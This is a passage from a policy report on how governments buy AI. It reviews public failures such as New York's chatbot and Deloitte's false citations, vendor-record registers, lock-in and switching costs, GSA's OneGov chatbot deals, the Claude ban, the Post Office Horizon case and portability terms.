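These buyers made different mistakes. New York's planning contracts had clear terms that the city apparently did not enforce. Michigan automated a bad rule, which a vendor could have implemented perfectly. The subway pilot had no contract, and the Australian contract let the buyer recover some money after the damage was done. A standard set of AI clauses would have helped some of these buyers much more than others.

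There is no public evidence that any of these products had to meet a limit on wrong results before people relied on it. The New York figures also show that a contract with such a limit must define what to count. A contract that required "95% accuracy" would have left the city and its auditors arguing over which questions to include, and one that allowed "5% false alarms" would have passed scanners whose alarms were nearly all false.

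### Successes that make no news

These four cases cannot show how often public AI fails, because people hear about these systems mostly when something goes wrong. Reporters have little reason to cover an agency whose chatbot works, or one that tests a chatbot, finds it unreliable and decides not to buy it.

Outsiders can also check some kinds of system much more easily than others. Any reporter could ask New York's chatbot a question, and any academic could look up Deloitte's references, which may be partly why outsiders found both faults. A faulty program for sorting tax audits or choosing military targets might run for years without an outsider seeing its output.

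The Deloitte case shows the same bias on a smaller scale. The AI use that the department approved produced no reported errors, while the unapproved use produced several. This could mean that reviewing risks beforehand works, or that footnotes are easier to check than code analysis.

A counter-example would be a public AI service that officials stopped or corrected because it failed a test they had set in advance. The subway pilot comes close, since the city tried the product before buying it and had signed nothing by October. But no pass mark is known, so it is unclear whether the false alarms deterred the city, or whether money or the inquiry into the pilot by the city's Department of Investigation mattered more.

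The best example of public buyers acting on failed tests is the competition to develop the FABULOS buses, where they excluded consortia that missed critical thresholds. But the buyers had planned from the start to drop some competitors and still had others to choose from. Officials who have already launched a service under the mayor's name would find the same decision much harder. Still, the example shows that public buyers will act on a failed test when they have agreed on the consequences beforehand.

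### Checking a bidder's record

A later buyer would like to know about a bidder's past failures before signing. Four existing records give only part of the answer.

| Record | Who can read it | What it shows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Press reports, including one that names FAST and CSG in connection with MiDAS | Depends on what the press covers |
| OECD incident monitor | Anyone | A short AI-written summary that names Evolv | Too brief to judge a vendor by |
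| Australian reports on consultancy contracts | Anyone | The supplier, the price and any notified breach of the supplier code | Only contracts of A$2 million or more |
| Australian register of serious underperformance | Federal buyers who need it | Confirmed failures on major digital contracts | Nothing from before July 2026 |

The incident databases are most useful for finding questions to ask. An official who found FAST's name next to MiDAS could ask the company what it had built and what the agency had specified. She should not assume the company was at fault, because a press report written during a lawsuit may give one side's account and leave out the outcome.

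The Australian government's consultancy reports look more official but have identified fewer problems. *Integrity in Procurement* (Australian Department of Finance, 2026) shows that the government had published three by February 2026, and that none recorded a breach of the supplier code. The latest lists several large Deloitte contracts, none with a notified breach. The contract with the false citations was too small to be included, so an official who relied on these reports would have thought Deloitte's record was clean.

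Australia's new register should be better for major projects. Guidance from the Digital Transformation Agency requires federal buyers to consult the register before they award an applicable contract. But it covers only failures since July 6, 2026 on strategic digital contracts. An earlier draft defined these as contracts worth more than A$4 million or otherwise strategically significant. The agency's *Digital Seller Underperformance Policy* also excludes any matter before a court from the register until the case ends. Under a similar rule, Michigan's contractors could have stayed off the register for years while the claimants' lawsuit went on.

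The register's limits are partly meant to be fair to sellers. A company could lose a lot of business over an entry, so the agency has to confirm each failure first, and buyers may not threaten a seller with the register during a project. An entry does not bar a company from bidding. However, state and local governments, which are the most likely to run services such as schools and policing, cannot report failures on their own contracts.

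Government AI inventories list the systems that agencies use. If an entry identifies the vendor and the contract, a buyer could use it to find other customers and call them for a reference. But an inventory can't list systems that agencies fail to report, and California went from reporting no high-risk systems to reporting six in a single year. An inventory also can't include problems that nobody recorded. FEMA's staff never documented the problems they found with their damage-assessment model, so the next agency to consider that model would have had to hear about them by word of mouth.

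A buyer may go ahead with a contract even when it knows about a failure. In November 2025 a news site found fake citations in a C$1.6 million report that Deloitte's Canadian firm had written for Newfoundland and Labrador, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. The province changed its contract templates ten days later. Canada's federal government knew about the errors but kept a C$1.1 million contract with the firm, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*. It was one of seven federal contracts with Deloitte that year, together worth about C$72 million, according to paNOW.

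Keeping the contract may have been reasonable, because false citations in one report are weak evidence about another team's work, and rival consultants use AI too. Australia's finance department was also reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Canada now makes suppliers disclose in advance how they will use AI. If it keeps a supplier that has submitted false citations, it could also check a sample of the references before paying for the next report.

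## Can a government leave its vendor?

Canada's government could have replaced Deloitte with another consulting firm without changing its own computer systems. An agency whose staff and software rely on one AI product would find it harder to switch. If leaving would cost the agency too much, the vendor can refuse a safety demand and still expect to keep the contract.

### How dependence builds

Some of an agency's dependence on its vendor is technical. The vendor may store the agency's records in a format that other products have trouble reading. If the agency switched to a rival product, engineers would have to rebuild the connections to case files, email and payment systems. Vendors also tune models on an agency's material. The agency may be able to reuse its training examples elsewhere, but the tuned model usually runs only on the vendor's service.

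Staff habits also make a government dependent on its vendor. Employees learn which prompts work and which mistakes to expect, and they build up saved projects. Procurement law specialist Jessica Tillipman thinks most people stay with a tool because switching is so much trouble. She said she "would weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

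Security rules and bundling narrow the choice further. Federal agencies can use only cloud providers that have FedRAMP approval or are in the process of getting it, so they may not yet be able to buy the safest product on the market. Google's federal deal for its Gemini chatbot also includes 20% off its cloud services and builds on an earlier 71% discount on its office software (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). A rival chatbot would have to work as well with the documents and email that an agency already keeps with Google.

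### When the incumbent can refuse

Suppose a rival's product costs the same as the current one but is safer, and the agency values the improvement at $20 million over the life of the contract. Switching would cost $30 million:

| Cost of switching | Amount |
|---|---|
| Converting records | $3 million |
| Rebuilding connections to other systems | $8 million |
| Retraining 10,000 staff, at 15 hours each and $60 an hour | $9 million |
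| Repeating custom tuning and tests | $4 million |
| Getting security approval and running both systems during the change | $6 million |

If B is the extra value of the rival's product and K is the cost of switching, the agency's gain from leaving is

B − K

Here that is −$10 million. The current vendor can refuse to make its product safer, and could even raise its price by almost $10 million, and the agency would still do better to stay. The vendor can probably estimate K fairly well, because it knows how many people use the product and which systems the product connects to.

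If K were only $12 million, the agency would gain $8 million by leaving, and the vendor would have to offer at least that much to keep the contract. But the vendor might offer a discount instead of a safer product, and an agency that wants safety has to turn the discount down.

The length of the new contract matters too, because the agency pays to switch only once. If the $20 million benefit is $5 million a year for four years, an eight-year contract with the rival would bring $40 million, more than the $30 million cost of switching. However, an official with a one-year budget may find it hard to spend $30 million now for benefits that arrive after she has left.

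### Chatbots for a dollar

In August 2025, GSA announced that each participating federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year (GSA, 2025). Six days later, it announced a similar deal under which Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini. Agencies had previously paid $191 per user a year for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 10,000 users would have paid $1.91 million a year.

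By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under GSA's OneGov programme, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were all due to end on September 30. Anthropic extended its offer by a month, and Google has extended its offer twice. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list whose title reflects the agency's new habit of calling AI "super intelligence", gave these terms on November 25:

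| Product | First OneGov price | Price in late November 2026 | Current offer ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage charges | December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off usage charges | January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |

Two smaller rivals, Grok and Perplexity, still cost less than 50 cents per agency until March 2027.

The new ChatGPT and Claude deals charge for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that neither deal has a minimum spend and that OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user. The research firm Gartner warns that customers find usage charges hard to predict. In FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026), an analyst at Forrester, another research firm, says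 a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

Suppose 9,000 of an agency's staff each use $5 of tokens a month at list price, and another 1,000 each use $200. At half price, the agency pays about $1.5 million a year, 82% of it for the heavy users. If it paid $1 the year before, it has to find that money or cut off the people who rely on the tool most.

### Trial or trap?

GSA presents the first deals as a trial. In its announcement of the new OpenAI deal (GSA, 2026), Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing arm, said agencies wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition." The terms partly support her account. An agency could try several rival products for a few dollars, and OpenAI's reseller told customers that subscriptions would not renew automatically. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) reports that some agencies used the offers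 to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA.

Tillipman thinks the low prices make the deals look low-risk, even though the real costs come later. Federal purchasing rules include a warning about vendors that bid below cost to win a first contract and recover the money afterwards. In March she advised agencies to secure their terms before the offers ended, because "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal".

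The vendors gave up a lot of revenue. GSA says its AI deals have saved about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access, though this probably overstates the vendors' loss, since many agencies would not have bought the tools at full price. Companies don't usually discount so heavily without expecting later sales, and a GSA official has said that prices will "eventually increase".

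Both accounts can be true. Staff can become dependent on a tool during an honest trial, whether or not the vendor planned it. But the government kept some bargaining power at renewal, since it got discounts, avoided minimum purchases and, according to GSA, added its own terms for protecting government data to the OpenAI deal. GSA mentioned no limit on wrong answers in its announcement. Agencies would have been better placed to ask for one in August 2025, when three developers were competing to give them chatbots and few staff had a favourite.

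### Replacing Claude

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The order tested how quickly the government could drop a vendor. Some agencies had six months to comply, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cut off its employees' main access the following Monday and told them to use its other approved tools, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. Employees could still use ChatGPT and Gemini. The Treasury and State departments said they were complying too, and the General Services Administration removed Anthropic from its shared AI platform and its main purchasing schedule, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

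Turning off a chatbot is much quicker than replacing it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, had its own AI platform, Elsa, which used Claude. An internal notice said that Gemini would become Elsa's main model, but both models stayed available while staff adjusted. One FDA employee told NOTUS that dropping Claude would "wipe out 18 months of efforts", including a year spent teaching reviewers to write prompts. The complaint shows that the FDA could lose work it had paid for even with a replacement ready, though one anonymous employee can't settle which model is better. The total cost of the change does not appear to have been published.

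The armed forces had less freedom to stop immediately. Tillipman noted in March that they reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An intelligence team can't easily retrain on another model during a conflict, and an untested replacement could be dangerous.

The civilian ban then ended before anyone could observe a complete replacement. A court order suspending the ban took effect on April 2, and GSA restored Anthropic's products the next day, according to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The Federal Communications Commission placed orders for Claude in May and July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The Energy Department's top IT official said "everybody wants"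 Claude.

Agencies may go back to a product because they think it is the best one, not because they are trapped. In that case B is negative and the cost of switching hardly matters. HHS is harder to explain this way, because it told its staff to do their work with other tools and then, seven months later, argued that only Claude could meet its needs. It made that argument in October, with the $1 deal about to end, when it announced that it planned to give Anthropic an interim contract without competition. Those needs included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis, and HHS described the requirement as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

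Tillipman called this an apparent admission of dependence and pointed out that HHS was describing fairly general chatbot services, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). HHS intends to hold an open competition later, so it may only be paying to avoid a gap in service. But a vendor that reads such a notice learns that the agency would rather skip a competition than go without its product for a few months.

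None of these agencies left because Claude had failed a safety test. A president can order a department to leave a vendor almost regardless of expense or disruption, but the official who manages a benefits chatbot usually can't, so a vendor has less reason to believe her if she threatens to leave.

### Horizon at the Post Office

The British Post Office shows how long an organization can stay with a vendor whose product has done serious harm. In 1999 it began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system now run by the Japanese company Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. Prosecutors relied on its figures in cases against more than 900 people who ran branches, and the Post Office itself brought most of them. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that the older version of the system had not been remotely robust.

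More than five years later the Post Office was still using Horizon. It had tried to move to IBM in the previous decade and given up, then started building its own replacement. By 2024 the press was reporting that the estimated cost had risen from £180 million to about £1.1 billion. Any new system had to work in more than 11,000 branches and connect to banks, the mail service and government departments without interrupting payments. Fujitsu said in January 2024 that it would not bid for new government work while a public inquiry continued, but the Post Office still had to extend its existing contract.

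The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was reliable and wasn't asking for a safer system, so lock-in doesn't explain the prosecutions. Dependence became the main problem later, when the Post Office wanted to leave and could not. The Post Office also had limited access to its own evidence, because Fujitsu held the detailed transaction records and the contract capped how many requests Fujitsu had to answer each year without further charge. An agency buying AI can avoid losing access to its evidence in this way by keeping its own copy of the logs.

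A chatbot is much easier to replace than Horizon, the accounting system for a national branch network. An AI system that decides claims or sends payments would be closer to Horizon in how hard it is to replace, and agencies are starting to connect AI to systems that do this work.

### Portability terms

M-25-22, OMB's memo on how agencies should buy AI, contains the main federal rules against lock-in. Contracts must include terms that reduce the risk that switching vendors becomes too expensive. These terms can include portable data and models, rights to code and models produced under the contract, clear pricing, and knowledge transfer, in which the outgoing vendor explains the system to its successor. An agency that decides not to renew should work with the vendor on a plan to transfer data in a usable format. OMB also wants agencies to look for signs of lock-in when they try out products,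 and to decide in advance what would make them stop using a system.

The memo lets agencies choose among these protections, so a contract could have clear pricing and still leave the agency with a model it can't move. It covers only purchases that agencies put out to bid from September 30, 2025, and renewals after that date. GSA announced the dollar deals for ChatGPT and Claude in August, so the memo may not have bound them at first. The memo exempts national security systems, which include much of the Pentagon's AI.

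Suppose portability terms in the worked example halve the cost of converting records, rebuilding connections and repeating the tuning. This cuts the cost of switching by $7.5 million to $22.5 million, which is still more than the rival is worth. The terms don't reduce the costs of retraining, security approval or running two systems at once, which make up half the original total. Vendors will also charge for the rights they give up, and a model tuned on top of a closed one can't be used without the closed model.

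OMB suggests favouring vendors that avoid bulk pricing, minimum spending requirements and exclusive discounts, because these terms encourage an agency to buy everything from one company. OneGov's government-wide discounts are hard to reconcile with this advice, though the new ChatGPT and Claude deals have no minimum spend.

Agencies may also overlook portability when they have other instructions to follow. In May 2026, the Energy Department issued a letter implementing Vought's memo on "unbiased AI". It lists eight items for officials to include when they invite bids, including accuracy thresholds, bias tests and notice of updates. Portability is not on the list, although M-25-22 still applies to the department.

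Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026) recommends a short first contract, with renewals that depend on performance. It warns against terms of five years or more with no way out, vendors that own the agency's data, and automatic renewals hidden in the fine print. A short contract costs more per year, because a vendor with $6 million of setup costs must recover $3 million a year over two years but only $1.2 million a year over five. The agency pays more for the chance to leave, and that chance is useful only if the agency keeps enough staff to run another competition.

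### A second supplier

HHS plans to choose several vendors in its later competition. This could reduce its dependence on any one vendor more than a portability clause would, because a second supplier already has security approval and some employees already know its product.

Suppose the agency in the example has portability terms and half its staff also use the rival's product. Retraining now costs $4.5 million, and approval and parallel running might cost $2 million. Adding $7.5 million for technical work brings the cost of switching to $14 million. The agency would gain $6 million by leaving, so its current vendor has to take the demand seriously.

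However, splitting a contract makes it less valuable to each vendor. The vendor in the earlier example needed a contract of at least $133 million to justify spending $40 million on safety. It would accept the requirement for a $200 million contract, but not for a $100 million share of one. The agency could instead promise 80% of the work to whichever vendor does better on its safety test. The winner would get $160 million, enough to justify the safety spending, and the other would stay ready to take over. The agency would also have to pay for testing both products, and should check that the two vendors don't resell the same developer's model.

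USAi, GSA's shared platform, gives agencies access to different developers' models, so staff can change models without learning new software. It used to be free, but Will (2026) reported in September, in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, that agencies now have to pay. The charge is a platform fee on top of usage charges. Agencies also depend on GSA's choices, since it could remove Claude from the platform for everyone at once.

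### Open-weight models

An agency can run an open-weight model on its own computers or move it to another hosting company. The developer can't withdraw or change the model in the middle of an operation, as the Pentagon said it feared Anthropic might. The agency can indefinitely keep the version it has tested, and any contractor can tune it. But the agency has to pay for computers and engineers, and install security fixes that a commercial service would handle.

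An agency can still become dependent on the model itself. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were widely adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

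That estimate is a forecast by politicians who want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. HHS, by contrast, cut off Claude in a day. But the estimate is believable for a company that has tuned a model heavily and built it into many products, because engineers would have to retest every product. An agency might also not know which model a contractor's product contains, but it can easily ask for that information in the contract.

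Openness also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. A developer that only publishes its model has no contract with the agency and appears to escape GSA's flow-down terms, and open licences usually disclaim any warranty. If the model gives harmful advice, the agency can pursue only the company that installed it, and that company may reply that it didn't train the model. If the agency installed the model itself, it has no vendor to pursue.

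The agency can avoid this by hiring a company to run the open model and accept responsibility for the results, including a limit on harmful errors. The company will charge for taking on that risk, so the agency will save less. But the agency can replace the company and keep the model, so switching should cost much less than with a closed product. This seems the best arrangement for an agency that can find an open model good enough for the work.

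### Tests that the agency owns

If an agency can't measure how much safer a rival is, it doesn't know whether B is $20 million or nothing. The benefits agency described earlier could find out by giving the rival the same kind of test as its current chatbot. Grading the answers would cost about another $53,000, which is very little compared with a $30 million decision.

The agency has to own the questions and the grading rules for this to work. If the current vendor owns them, the agency can't use them to compare vendors after it leaves. Keeping the questions secret, as OMB wants, is difficult because a vendor that hosts its own chatbot receives each one during the test. Even if the contract forbids training on them, the agency would struggle to detect a breach. It should therefore pay caseworkers to write new questions every year. Several agencies could share that cost, provided they don't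 publish the questions.

An agency can also measure the cost of leaving its vendor before it needs to leave. It could move 100 employees to the rival's product for a week each year and record what stopped working, which files would not transfer and how much time people lost. At $60 an hour, this would cost $240,000 in staff time even if they got nothing done all week. The agency would then have its own estimate of K when it discussed renewal with the vendor.
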